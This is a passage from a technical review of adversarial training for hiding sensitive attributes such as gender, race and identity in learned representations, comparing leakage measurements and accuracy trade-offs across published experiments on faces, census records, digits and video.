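More recent models show the same gap. In one version of Öztürk and colleagues' method, the adversary received a noisy copy of each face representation, while the system stored the copy without noise. At four penalty weights between 10 and 10,000, the adversary predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, but a neural network trained afterwards on the stored representations reached at least 62.2%. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), adversarial training gradually weakened the adversary's predictions, but a separate logistic regression could still recover a considerable part of the hidden attributes.

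Some papers nevertheless measure leakage with classifiers used during training. *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) removes parts of a network to make it smaller and more private. It attaches a linear classifier to each block, trains the network to make these classifiers uninformative, and reports the last classifier's accuracy as the leakage. On celebrity photos, that accuracy fell from 87.6% to 62.7%. A new nonlinear attacker might recover considerably more sensitive information.

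### Larger adversaries, and more of them

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the training adversary by increasing its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. The largest adversary lowered the fresh attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For race in the sentiment experiment, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original. For age, 500 units helped, but with 5,000 the attacker reached 60.2% accuracy, higher than with no adversary.

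Training against several adversaries at once worked somewhat better. Each starts from different random weights, so they may pick up different traces of the attribute. With five adversaries, the fresh attacker's accuracy fell to 54.8% for race in the sentiment experiment, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With two, however, its accuracy for race was 57.4%, slightly higher than with one. With ten, the network could not learn the task.

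Elazar and Goldberg also made race and sentiment strongly related in the training data, with an 80/20 split. A new attacker then predicted race correctly 73.5% of the time without protection, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Every larger single adversary protected race less well than the original, with the attacker correct 63.8% to 69.4% of the time. Resetting the adversary's weights every few rounds or giving it more layers brought no further improvement in their experiments. A stronger adversary is therefore worth trying, but you can only tell whether it helped by training a new attacker.

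### Faces, scenes and reviews

Song and Shmatikov tested adversarial training on more kinds of data in 2019. Their new attacker also had the same architecture as the training adversary, with two hidden layers. The table shows five of their datasets.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy before and after | Baseline guess for the attribute | Attacker before | Fresh attacker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
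| Gender from a face (UTKFace) | Race | 90.4%, 90.2% | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Patient mortality index | Age range | 84.3%, 80.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Author's age from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 76.2%, 58.0% | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |
| Indoor or outdoor photo (Places365) | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 91.4%, 90.8% | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Review score (Yelp) | Which of 137 authors | 57.8%, 56.8% | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% |

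On faces, adversarial training removed nearly half of the attacker's advantage over the baseline guess and barely reduced gender accuracy. An advantage of almost 11 points remained. The relation between gender and race does not explain it, because the two are nearly unrelated in this dataset.

The worst result was on the tweets, where the network lost more than half of its advantage on the task while the attacker lost only about an eighth of theirs. Some conflict between hiding authors and predicting age is unavoidable, because each author belongs to one age group, so a representation that hid authors perfectly would contain nothing about age. But that doesn't explain why so much information about the authors remained after accuracy on the task had fallen so far.

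Song and Shmatikov also tested the variational upper bound of Moyer and colleagues. It hid the kind of scene much better, with the attacker only 2.3% accurate, but lowered task accuracy to 89.8%. On faces, it left race as easy to predict and lowered gender accuracy by two points more than adversarial training did.

An earlier study of adversarial training on the medical records had reported much less leakage. Song and Shmatikov point out that the study used logistic regression, a weaker attacker than the adversary the encoder had already learned to defeat.

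### A larger penalty can increase leakage

If too much of S remains, raising the penalty weight may not help. For the tweets, Song and Shmatikov found that a higher weight hurt performance on the task, while the attacker's accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same. For UTKFace and the Yelp reviews, it made the attacker more accurate. They suggest that the adversary may have overpowered the rest of the training.

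Magliolo and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they tried to hide the background in photos of birds in front of land or water. Their classifier's accuracy at identifying the background fell from 91.5% with no penalty to 69.2% at a penalty weight of 1, then rose to 83.6% at a weight of 1,000.

How the encoder is initialized can determine whether raising the weight helps or hurts privacy. Öztürk and colleagues normally initialize the encoder from principal components, and the best fresh attacker's accuracy on gender then fell from 54.5% to 51.7% as the weight rose from 3 to 30. With random initialization, the attacker's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 65.8% over the same range. A designer who didn't run a new attack in the second case would not have known that raising the weight had made privacy worse.

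### Attributes that never vary in training

Adversarial training needs examples of each value of S, because the adversary can't learn to predict S from data in which it never varies. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then used them to compute representations of faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian. A new attacker predicted race from these representations with 62.0% accuracy when the classifier's training faces were all White or all Black, 60.9% when they were all Asian and 60.8% when they were all Indian. With a classifier trained on all four races, the attacker's accuracy was 62.2%.

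The features that distinguish men from women in a photo evidently also help to distinguish races, even if the network wasn't trained to do so. Song and Shmatikov conclude that no known technique could hide an attribute that is missing from the training data. This is right for methods that rely on labels for S, but compressing Z, as the variational upper bound does, could remove some of the information without them.

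### Mapping protected features back to ordinary ones

A fresh attacker can miss information too. Song and Shmatikov designed a second attack, which they call de-censoring, that turns the protected representation into one from which S is easier to read. It has three parts:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary network to predict S from labelled inputs, such as photos of known scenes. Its inner layers produce features in which S is easy to find.
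2. The attacker runs the same inputs through the protected encoder and trains a small network T to turn each protected Z into the ordinary features for that input. Training minimises the squared distance ‖T(Z) − Z_ordinary‖².
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict S from T(Z), then applies T and the classifier to a stranger's Z.

On Places365, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 12.6% to 19.7%. On UTKFace, it raised accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, which undid about two thirds of the protection. Against the variational upper bound, it raised accuracy on scenes only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

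T computes its output from Z alone, so any information about S in that output must already have been in Z, where the direct attack failed to find it. One likely reason is that a label gives the attacker only one value per photo to learn from, while the ordinary features give many. Even a fresh attacker's accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on what Z reveals about S.

### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing an encoder:

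1. Fix the encoder, and give the attackers everything that the server would receive.
2. Divide the people whose S is known into three groups: one for training the attackers, one for choosing their settings and one for the final measurement. Nobody should be in more than one group.
3. Check that the attackers can find S in an unprotected representation, and that they do no better than the baseline guess after training on shuffled labels.
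4. Train several kinds of attacker on the protected Z, and choose the one that does best on the people set aside for choosing settings.
5. Measure that attacker's accuracy on the final group. Compare it with the baseline guess and with an attacker who knows only the task label.
6. Train the encoder again from different random weights, and repeat the attacks.

### Several kinds of attacker

Öztürk and colleagues use four kinds of attacker: logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, a support vector classifier, and a nearest-neighbour attacker that finds the most similar representations with known labels and takes a vote among those labels. Logistic regression alone would be a poor test because it can miss information that another attacker recovers. After LEACE, for example, it predicted gender with 48.0% accuracy, while the neural network reached 96.0%.

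But the neural network isn't always the strongest attacker. In one experiment with a nonlinear encoder, it scored 50.0% on gender and logistic regression 50.8%, while the best nearest-neighbour attacker scored 64.3%. That encoder was also useless for recognising faces, so a representation can be nearly worthless for its task and still reveal gender.

Reporting the best of several attackers slightly exaggerates leakage, since one of them may be lucky. If Z revealed nothing, the best of four attackers would score about 51.6% on average in a test on 1,000 people, assuming the attackers' errors were unrelated. Öztürk and colleagues therefore count anything up to 52.5% as near chance. Choosing the best attacker on one group of people and measuring its accuracy on another removes this bias.

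Removal can succeed by their standard. Their best version kept gender leakage below 52.5% and still accepted 82.4% of photo pairs of the same person, compared with 97.6% without removal, while wrongly accepting one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

### Enough labelled data, from similar people

The labelled examples used to train an attacker should resemble the people under attack. Öztürk and colleagues first trained their attackers on one collection of face photos and tested them on others. They then trained new attackers on half of each test collection and tested them on the other half. For one version of their method, the attackers' accuracy on ethnicity rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, where chance was 25%. For the version with a weight of 30, which had looked safe for gender at 51.7%, accuracy on gender rose only to 53.6%.

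Keeping all of a person's photos in a single group matters because face representations identify people. An attacker who has another photo of the same person and knows that person's gender can recover it by matching the two faces. A test that splits a person's photos across groups can therefore overstate what the attacker could learn about a stranger. For the same reason, removal cannot protect people whose photo and gender the attacker already has.

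How an attacker is trained also matters. One neural attacker trained by Öztürk and colleagues labelled every face with the more common gender because they hadn't put its inputs on the same scale or given both genders equal weight. Anyone who overlooked these training problems would have reported perfect privacy.

### A positive control

An attacker's failure to find S in a protected representation is informative only if the same attacker can find S when it is there. Elazar and Goldberg's results on encoders trained without an adversary served as this control, since attackers of the same design recovered race, gender and age from those encoders.

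Without a control, an experiment can test an attribute that was never detectable. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders that send features over a noisy radio link. In one experiment, the task was to recognise a spoken word while hiding which of ten groups the speaker belonged to. The groups were arbitrary and unrelated to how people sounded. Even without protection, attackers identified the speaker's group no better than someone who knew only the word.

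Eid and colleagues then grouped the speakers by the sound of their voices. A classifier using the raw sound features identified the new groups with 56.4% accuracy, compared with 25.1% for always naming the largest group. Attackers given the unprotected representation scored only 23.3%, and those given the protected one scored 22.6%. Both scores are below the 25.1% baseline, and the 0.7-point difference between them could easily be chance. The control therefore showed that S was present in the input X, but not that the attackers could have found it in Z.

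Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, describe how often such checks can fail. They re-examined four sets of experiments from one research programme on language models that a user's device and a server train together. The defences were decoy data, added noise, coarser rounding and secret-key transformations, so the results don't show how well adversarial training works. But the same measurement errors could occur in any test of a representation.

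One set of experiments covered 19 configurations and required 24 probes, which are classifiers trained to recover particular information. Only four passed the checks meant to come before the real test. Those four still found leaks in 13 configurations, and the findings stand because a working attacker needs to succeed only once to prove a leak. Low scores from the other 20 could not have shown that a defence worked, since a claim of privacy requires every relevant attacker to be working and still fail.

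In another set of experiments, the labels were off by one token because the researchers had paired each token's representation with the token that followed it. They thought they were testing whether an attacker could recover the user's text, but they were testing whether an attacker could predict the next token. A low score would have made the representations look private even if the current token was easy to recover.

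A third error was to test privacy using only part of what the server received. The device mixed decoys with real data, and tests on the representations alone met the privacy standard. But the device also returned gradients to the server during training, and these were exactly zero for the decoys, so the server could separate real data from decoys perfectly in all 4,096 batches inspected in each run. Split inference doesn't return gradients, but the server may receive other data along with Z, such as a user's earlier requests, and the attackers used in testing should have that data too.

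### The right baseline, and repeated runs

Balanced accuracy is the attacker's accuracy averaged over the values of S, which is convenient when some values are more common than others. For a yes/no attribute, the baseline guess always scores 50%. A balanced accuracy of 52.5% on such an attribute corresponds to an advantage of 0.05 in the measure of Zhao and colleagues.

When Y is correlated with S, an attacker can use Y to guess S. With Elazar and Goldberg's 80/20 split, an attacker could have guessed race with 80% accuracy from the sentiment alone. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, where that strategy scores 50%, to isolate what Z reveals about race beyond the sentiment label. But leakage through the label matters just as much to a person whose data reaches the server, so it makes sense to report both kinds of leakage.

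Leakage measured in a single run can be very misleading. In an experiment on celebrity photos, Magliolo and colleagues chose the penalty weight with the lowest leakage, 62.0%. The next weight they tried gave 63.9%, and the standard deviation across runs was 14.8 points, so the choice between the two weights was close to arbitrary. By contrast, when Öztürk and colleagues repeated four of their settings with different random seeds, leakage changed by at most 0.8 points.

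The average over runs can also hide a bad run. In one experiment that Politis and Pappas reviewed, an attacker recovered 3.7% of tokens overall, but 5.7% in the worst of three sessions. A user gets whichever encoder the company deploys, so the worst result matters as well as the average.

### When a fresh attacker finds nothing more

A new attacker does not always do better than the one used in training. Eid and colleagues also tested their method on celebrity photos, with smiling as the task and sex as the hidden attribute. They refit a version of LEACE every five rounds while the encoder trains, so that the encoder can't move the attribute to directions an older eraser would miss. The standard attacker scored 54.8%, and a deeper network trained from scratch on the finished representations scored 57.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Guessing sex from the smiling label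 alone would score 58.0%.

The result is less impressive because there was little information about sex to remove. Attackers predicted sex with only 56.9% accuracy from an encoder with no privacy mechanism, and switching off every privacy term in Eid and colleagues' system left the attacker's accuracy unchanged at 55.3%. The low scores are more credible because the attackers could find sex in this kind of representation, reaching 70.6% against an encoder trained with gradient reversal. However, this also means that gradient reversal, the standard adversarial method, leaked far more than no protection at all.

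Eid and colleagues tried an attacker meant to be even stronger, with a larger network, ten times as much training and a choice of four learning rates. It reached 53.5% accuracy against their method, less than the 55.2% the standard attacker scored on the same encoders. They acknowledge that this may be because they chose the learning rate by the attacker's accuracy on its own training examples, which favours memorising them. More computing power does not guarantee a stronger attack, and a score below the baseline guess is a reason to check the attacker before concluding that the defence works.

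## How much accuracy is lost on standard datasets as the penalty grows?

Researchers measure how much accuracy is lost to privacy by training a series of encoders with increasing penalty weights and recording each one's task accuracy and leakage. On standard datasets, the first increases usually remove most of the measured leakage and lower accuracy by a point or two, while removing the rest lowers accuracy by more. Few of these experiments used strong attackers, so the true loss at a given level of privacy is probably larger than the published curves suggest.

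### How to read a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots task accuracy against the attacker's accuracy, with one point for each penalty weight λ. It starts at λ = 0, with an ordinary encoder, and ends where the encoder is useless and both accuracies are no better than baseline guessing. A good method lowers the attacker's accuracy a long way before task accuracy starts to fall.

One encoder is clearly better than another if it leaks less and is at least as accurate on the task. If one paper reports 84% task accuracy and 60% attacker accuracy, and another reports 82% and 55%, neither result is clearly better, and both could come from the same method at different penalty weights. A single pair of accuracies is therefore little evidence of how good a method is.

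Methods can't be usefully compared at the same λ, because λ means something different in each. In adversarial training it multiplies a cross-entropy loss, while in an HSIC penalty it multiplies a kernel score that is often much smaller. Even among adversarial methods, the scale of the loss varies. An adversary with no information about the attribute has a loss of 0.69 for a balanced yes/no attribute and 3.4 for identity among 30 people. Some papers put the weight on the task loss instead, so a larger weight means less privacy. Others use weights of λ and 1 − λ, which makes 0.7 equivalent to 2.3 in the usual notation. The training schedule also matters, because an encoder trained against a better-trained adversary can remove more sensitive information at the same λ.

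### Nine methods on census records and faces

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods and repeated each experiment ten times:

- three adversarial methods: Hamm's minimax filter, gradient reversal and maximum entropy;
- two linear filters, one based on covariance (privacy partial least squares) and one on how well a linear rule separates the groups (privacy linear discriminant analysis);
- two methods with no privacy term: ordinary training and principal component analysis;
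- two forms of differential privacy: noise added to the representation, and noise added to the gradients during training.

One dataset was Adult, 1994 census data on about 45,000 people. The task was to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 while hiding gender, age (over 35 or not) or education (college or not). The hidden attribute was deleted from the inputs. On the other dataset, UTKFace, the task was to recognise gender while hiding age or whether the person was white.

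The three adversarial methods, the discriminant filter, and noise added to the representation hid the attributes best, while ordinary training and principal components hid them worst. Both forms of differential privacy could lower task accuracy substantially. Heavy noise removed the task information along with the sensitive attribute, and light noise preserved both.

This comparison puts differential privacy at a disadvantage. Noise in the gradients is meant to protect people in the training data, not new users, and noise on the representation was scored only on how well it hid one attribute. The weaker gradient setting on the census data also guaranteed practically no privacy, because its ε of 33.7 allows one person's record to make an outcome up to about 400 trillion times as likely.

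For the adversarial methods, Zhao and colleagues also report how accuracy on the census data changed with λ. Each table entry gives the task accuracy before the slash and the adversary's accuracy after it, in per cent. The baseline guess is correct 75.2% of the time for income, 67.5% for gender and 54.6% for age.

| Hidden attribute | Method | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
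| Gender | Minimax filter | 85.0 / 74.1 | 85.0 / 66.8 | 84.8 / 66.3 | 84.6 / 67.4 |
| Gender | Gradient reversal | 85.0 / 74.1 | 84.7 / 66.8 | 84.5 / 66.8 | 83.9 / 67.6 |
| Gender | Maximum entropy | 85.0 / 74.1 | 84.5 / 69.3 | 84.1 / 69.0 | 78.9 / 57.0 |
| Age | Minimax filter | 84.7 / 71.9 | 84.7 / 65.2 | 84.7 / 54.2 | 84.5 / 55.7 |
| Age | Gradient reversal | 84.7 / 71.9 | 84.4 / 64.9 | 84.5 / 53.6 | 84.2 / 53.8 |
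| Age | Maximum entropy | 84.7 / 71.9 | 83.8 / 66.3 | 81.9 / 62.0 | 78.0 / 54.0 |

The minimax filter and gradient reversal both reduced the adversary's accuracy to about that of the baseline guess, while task accuracy fell by half a point or less. The minimax filter lost less accuracy than gradient reversal here, although Zhao and colleagues write that it loses a lot at large weights.

Maximum entropy became unstable at λ = 5. When the aim was to hide gender, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 4.5 points for task accuracy and 16.8 points for the adversary's accuracy. The adversary's accuracy averaged 57.0%, but an adversary that called everyone a man in seven runs and everyone a woman in three would have almost exactly the same average and spread. The low average is therefore not evidence of better privacy.

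Privacy may have required a larger loss of accuracy than these results suggest. Zhao and colleagues do not describe training a fresh attacker, and several of their adversary's scores are slightly below the baseline guess, which any competent attacker can match. When Moyer and colleagues trained a fresh attacker on adversarially trained encoders for the same census data, it predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy, although their encoders were built differently.

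Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of gender leakage here. Men are the majority among both high and low earners in this dataset, so someone who knows a person's income should still guess "man". A representation could therefore reveal income exactly without raising the attacker's accuracy above 67.5%, even though income and gender are related. Age is a more sensitive test, because knowing only a person's true income raises the accuracy of the best guess about age from 54.6% to 59.2%.

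### Digits, faces and motion data in 2026

Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026) give a more detailed curve in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*. Their encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian and samples Z from it. The term that hides S is an ordinary adversary's loss, which gives only a lower bound on the leakage, although they call the method variational.

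Their main test used images of handwritten digits. The task was to predict the sum of two digits, which ranges from 0 to 18, while hiding whether it was even or odd. They report ROC-AUC (AUC). Their weight β multiplies the task loss, so the table also gives the approximate λ in the usual notation.

| β | λ, roughly | Task AUC | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy term | 0 | 0.987 | 0.943 |
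| 8 | 0.125 | 0.987 | 0.814 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.587 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.956 | 0.523 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.892 | 0.512 |

Increasing the penalty from zero to λ = 1 lowered the attacker's AUC by 0.41 and the task's by only 0.009. Increasing it from 1 to 10 lowered the attacker's AUC by only another 0.02, but the task's by 0.086. Shortening Z also lowered both. At λ = 1, going from 200 numbers in Z to 40 reduced the attacker's AUC from 0.612 to 0.508 and the task's from 0.984 to 0.934.

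These figures must greatly understate the loss of accuracy. The sum determines its parity, although Alsulaimawi and Liu treat the two as independent, so anyone who predicts the sum correctly also gets the parity right. If the best possible attacker had an AUC of 0.531 on an evenly split attribute, nobody could guess the parity correctly more than 53.1% of the time, and nobody could predict the sum correctly more often than that.

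A task AUC of 0.978 does not rule this out. Suppose Z reveals only which pair the sum belongs to, such as 8 or 9, or 10 or 11. The task AUC, averaged over the 19 possible sums, would be about 0.97, but the best guess at the sum would be right only 55% of the time. So either the protected encoder gives poor accuracy on the sum, or the attacker failed to detect a parity that could be computed from the sum. Accuracy on the sum would show which is true, but Alsulaimawi and Liu don't report it.

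Alsulaimawi and Liu also varied the correlation between Y and S in synthetic data. As it rose from 0 to 1, the task AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.867, and the attacker's AUC rose from 0.531 to 0.592. In theory, the task should suffer as Y and S become more closely related, but the figures at full correlation are odd. If Y and S were yes/no labels that always agreed, an attacker could use the task classifier to predict S and reach an AUC of 0.867, well above the reported 0.592. Alsulaimawi and Liu acknowledge that they describe the synthetic data only briefly, so this experiment is weak evidence about the size of the loss.

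Another experiment changed how many times the classifiers were updated before each encoder update. With no updates, the attacker's AUC was 0.891. It fell to 0.623 with one update, 0.531 with two and 0.508 with ten, while the task AUC fell from 0.982 to 0.971. The penalty weight λ was the same throughout, so its value is hard to interpret without the training schedule. However, in the published algorithm this setting also controls how often the task classifier is updated, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary.

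The attackers were only partly independent of the training adversary. Alsulaimawi and Liu trained new ones on the finished representations, but gave them the same neural network architecture as the adversary and did not tune them. They acknowledge that a much larger attacker might recover more sensitive information. Because they tested only one architecture, their results also don't show what other kinds of attacker would recover.

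On celebrity photos, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was hidden, the task AUC was 0.924 and the attacker's was 0.547. On phone motion data, where the task was to recognize activity and the person's identity was hidden, the task AUC was 0.891 and the attacker's was 0.523. Alsulaimawi and Liu write that task performance stays within about one point of an unprotected encoder on all three datasets, but they give the unprotected result only for digits. For the other two datasets, readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost or whether the attackers could have found S in an unprotected representation.

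### Focal entropy on CIFAR-100 and CelebA

Klein and Nabi test several methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, where the task is to predict an image's category while hiding its class. They plot a full curve for each method but give numbers for only one point on each curve. The last column below shows the accuracy of an attacker who takes the predicted category and picks one of its five classes at random.

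| Method | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Guessing from the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 74% | 80% | 15% |
| Maximum entropy | 71% | 16% | 14% |
| Kernel method | 80% | 16% | 16% |
| Orthogonal disentanglement | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| Focal entropy | 82% | 16% | 16% |

No useful encoder can reduce the attacker's accuracy to 1%, which Klein and Nabi describe as the ideal because there are 100 classes. An encoder with 82% accuracy on the category lets an attacker name the class correctly at least 16.4% of the time, which is the rate they measured. Focal entropy therefore left almost nothing for their attacker to find beyond the answer to the task. On this dataset, the attacker's minimum accuracy rises to 20% as task accuracy approaches 100%.

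The representation learned by ordinary adversarial training can support higher accuracy on the category task than the reported 74%. An attacker using it identifies the class correctly 80% of the time, and knowing the class gives the category, so the category can be predicted correctly at least that often.

Klein and Nabi copied the other methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in networks and training may explain some of the gaps. Their own ablation is a fairer comparison. Replacing focal entropy with ordinary entropy in their system left the attacker's score at 16% but lowered task accuracy from 82% to 70%. However, the dataset has groups of similar classes, which suit the method especially well.

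On CelebA, the task was to predict 40 yes/no attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses, while hiding which of 10,177 celebrities was in the photo. Without adversarial training, average task accuracy was 91% and the attacker identified 75.1% of photos correctly. Focal entropy reduced the attacker's accuracy to below 1%, with task accuracy at 90%. With ordinary entropy, task accuracy was also 90%, but the attacker's accuracy was 6.1%.

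Many of the attributes are rare (only about 2% of the photos show a bald person, for example), so always predicting the more common value of each attribute would be right about 81% of the time on average. The unprotected encoder was only about ten points better than this baseline, and the one-point loss from focal entropy was about a tenth of that margin.

Focal entropy made people much harder to identify, but the attacker still identified the right person 0.7% of the time, and a network with roughly twice the capacity did so 0.9% of the time. Guessing at random among 10,177 people would be right 0.01% of the time, so these attackers did 70 to 90 times better than chance. Many facts about people also remained easy to predict from the representation, including gender, which could be predicted with 95.8% accuracy because it was one of the 40 task attributes.

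### Why the same faces give different costs

The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on which attributes are involved. In *Interpreting Disparate Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Adversarial Learning via Attribute Correlation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained encoders for many pairs of attributes on two collections of face photos. Hiding gender reduced accuracy only a little when the task was to detect smiling, but a lot when it was to detect heavy makeup.

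They separate two possible causes. The attributes may occur together in the training data, as makeup and being female do, or the network may use the same features to recognise both, so removing the evidence for one makes the other harder to recognise.

To measure shared features, they trained an encoder whose output numbers were meant to be independent of one another, and then a classifier for each attribute on top of it. If w_Y and w_S are the weights of the classifiers for Y and S, the overlap is

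(w_Y · w_S) / ‖w_Y‖²

It is high when the task classifier relies on the same numbers as the classifier for S. For makeup and gender, it was about 0.7 in both datasets.

They then balanced the training photos so that all four combinations of Y and S were equally common. Detecting makeup while hiding gender still lowered task accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary training, and gender leaked much more than when the task was to detect smiling. Across all pairs, the overlap correlated at −0.63 with task performance and 0.58 with leakage.

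Y and S are independent in the balanced data, so this loss probably comes from the encoder's features, the training method or the small training set of 3,000 photos per encoder. A better encoder might avoid most of it.

Task performance fell more when the training data were skewed. Zhang and colleagues measure skew with a score that equals the squared correlation between the two attributes when each is evenly split. Performance changed little up to a score of 0.3, dropped steeply above 0.4 and dropped further above 0.6. A score of 0.64 means that nine photos in ten fit the pattern, for instance showing either a woman with makeup or a man without. If the population had the same skew, the triangle bound would imply an average error of at least 40% for any encoder that hid gender completely.

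But Zhang and colleagues always tested on balanced photos, so their results include the harm from learning a pattern that is absent from the test data. The results don't directly show how much accuracy would be lost in a skewed population. The score can also be misleading when attributes are unbalanced. For example, two unrelated attributes that each appear in 90% of photos would score 0.41.

For pairs with little overlap, a high penalty weight lowered task accuracy a lot without noticeably improving privacy. Zhang and colleagues also report a single score, leakage divided by task performance, where lower is better. An encoder that sends the same numbers for every photo gets a perfect score of zero because it leaks nothing, even though its output is useless for the task, so it is better to look at the whole curve of leakage against task performance.

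### Can privacy and accuracy improve together?

Liu, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Adversarial Network*, report that hiding information made their encoders more accurate. They trained encoders against a network that tries to reconstruct the input and, where the data had a suitable label, another that predicts a private attribute. In a demonstration with a phone app, the task was to recognise what a driver was doing while hiding who was driving:

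| Sent to the app | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on identity |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Features from ordinary training | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| Features from adversarial training | 99.1% | 23.1% |

The demonstration used only 80 photos, so each photo counts for 1.25 percentage points. The gain over the original photos is smaller than that, and the gain over ordinary features is two or three photos. The attacker still identified the correct driver more than twice as often as random guessing among the ten drivers would.

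Adversarial training also did better in the main tests, which used thousands of examples, but the gain depended on the settings. Task accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 99.8% on the driver photos and from 85.1% to 99.3% on the motion data, so some versions lost a lot of accuracy.

A penalty cannot add information about the task, because any information Z contains about Y was already in the input. A perfect classifier would therefore do at least as well with the original photo. If a penalty raises accuracy, the network trained without it was not making the best use of its data.

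That can easily happen with small datasets. Suppose one driver wears a red jumper in their training photos and happens to be texting in most of them. An ordinary network may learn to treat red jumpers as a sign of texting. Penalising the network for encoding the driver's identity discourages this shortcut, much as other regularisation discourages memorising chance patterns in the training data. The benefit should be greatest for drivers who weren't in the training data, and smallest when there is plenty of data or when S really helps predict Y.

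Liu and colleagues' test does not establish this explanation. An attacker can name a driver only after seeing labelled photos of them, so the identity test had to use drivers the attacker had already seen. New drivers would test the explanation better. The comparison was also uneven. Liu and colleagues tried five or six weightings for their own encoder and picked the best for each dataset, but they describe the ordinary network's layers and report no similar search for it. A well-tuned baseline would have had as many attempts, including some with other forms of regularisation.

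The census experiments of Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that small gains in both accuracy and privacy are possible. With gradient reversal at λ = 0.1, hiding education raised income accuracy from 84.9% to 85.3% and lowered the adversary's accuracy from 70.9% to 60.8%. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points over ten runs, so the gain in income accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was less than half a point and did not appear when they hid gender or age, and ordinary regularisation might have produced it too.

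### Which shapes recur

The most common curve is nearly flat at first and then bends sharply. It appears for digits, for weakly related pairs of face attributes and, with maximum entropy, for gender in the census data. The shape may be partly mathematical, since the theoretical limits for numerical attributes look similar. Weak adversaries can also produce it, because they can no longer detect S while much of it remains in the representation. Removing S then appears to reduce accuracy less in the early part of the curve than it really does.

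Some curves stay almost flat across all the weights tested, as the minimax filter's does on the census data. They would eventually fall if the weight became high enough to make the encoder useless. In other curves, the attacker's accuracy has a floor above the baseline guess, because the task answer reveals something about S. On CIFAR-100 this floor is a fifth of the task accuracy. A result below the floor is a sign of a weak attacker, since anyone could predict S better by using the task classifier.

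Leakage can start rising again at high penalty weights, as Song and Shmatikov found on faces and reviews. A designer who tries only one high weight could easily mistake this failure for an unavoidable trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

The attackers in these five studies were all neural networks, most with designs close to that of the training adversary. Öztürk and colleagues ran stricter tests with four kinds of attacker, and their results suggest a larger loss of accuracy in face recognition. Part of that loss comes from the task itself, because a person's identity determines their gender.

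These studies don't provide enough evidence to estimate reliably how much accuracy is lost on Adult, UTKFace and CelebA for a given level of privacy. Doing so would require repeated runs at many penalty weights, several kinds of tuned attacker at each weight, and an equally well-tuned network without a penalty for comparison. It is also unclear how the tradeoff changes with larger models, since most of these encoders were small networks trained from scratch.

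## How large is the loss for video, speech, brain signals and recommendations?

In published results on data other than photos and tables, hiding an attribute lowers accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. The relation between the task label Y and the sensitive attribute S explains only part of this range. The quality of the unprotected model and the strength of the attackers matter at least as much.

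### Actors in a video

A home camera could recognise falls or visitors without revealing to a company who lives there. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained an encoder for this purpose in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (2019). The encoder alters every frame on the device, and a server runs an action recogniser on the resulting video, Z.

One experiment used videos of two people interacting in one of eight ways, such as pushing. The attribute to hide was which of 13 pairs of actors appeared. Every pair performed all eight interactions, so knowing the action barely helps identify the pair.

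Wu and colleagues trained the encoder against up to eight adversaries at once, updating it to confuse whichever was most confident. In some versions, they also restarted the adversaries from random weights every 100 rounds. They then froze the encoder, trained ten new attackers with different architectures from the adversaries, and reported the best one's result.

| Protection | Action accuracy | Best attacker's accuracy on the pair |
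|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| Resolution reduced 16 times | 64.4% | 97.2% |
| Bodies blacked out | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Maximum entropy, one adversary | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| Maximum entropy, eight adversaries | 80.8% | 67.2% |
| Maximum entropy, eight adversaries, restarted | 82.2% | 47.7% |

With eight adversaries, restarting lowered the attacker's accuracy by almost 20 points, although it had not further improved Elazar and Goldberg's results on tweets. The best version still lost 6.6 points of action accuracy, and the attacker remained about six times as accurate as random guessing among 13 pairs. Since the actions and the pairs are nearly unrelated, a better method might avoid most of the loss in action accuracy.

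Other experiments hid attributes such as nudity and personal relationships. Wu and colleagues measured leakage by class-based mean average precision (cMAP), which is the mean of the attacker's average precision over all attributes. Average precision is high for an attribute if the attacker ranks the images that have it above those that don't. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the attribute, so a cMAP of 60% could mean a serious leak or none, depending on how common the attributes are.

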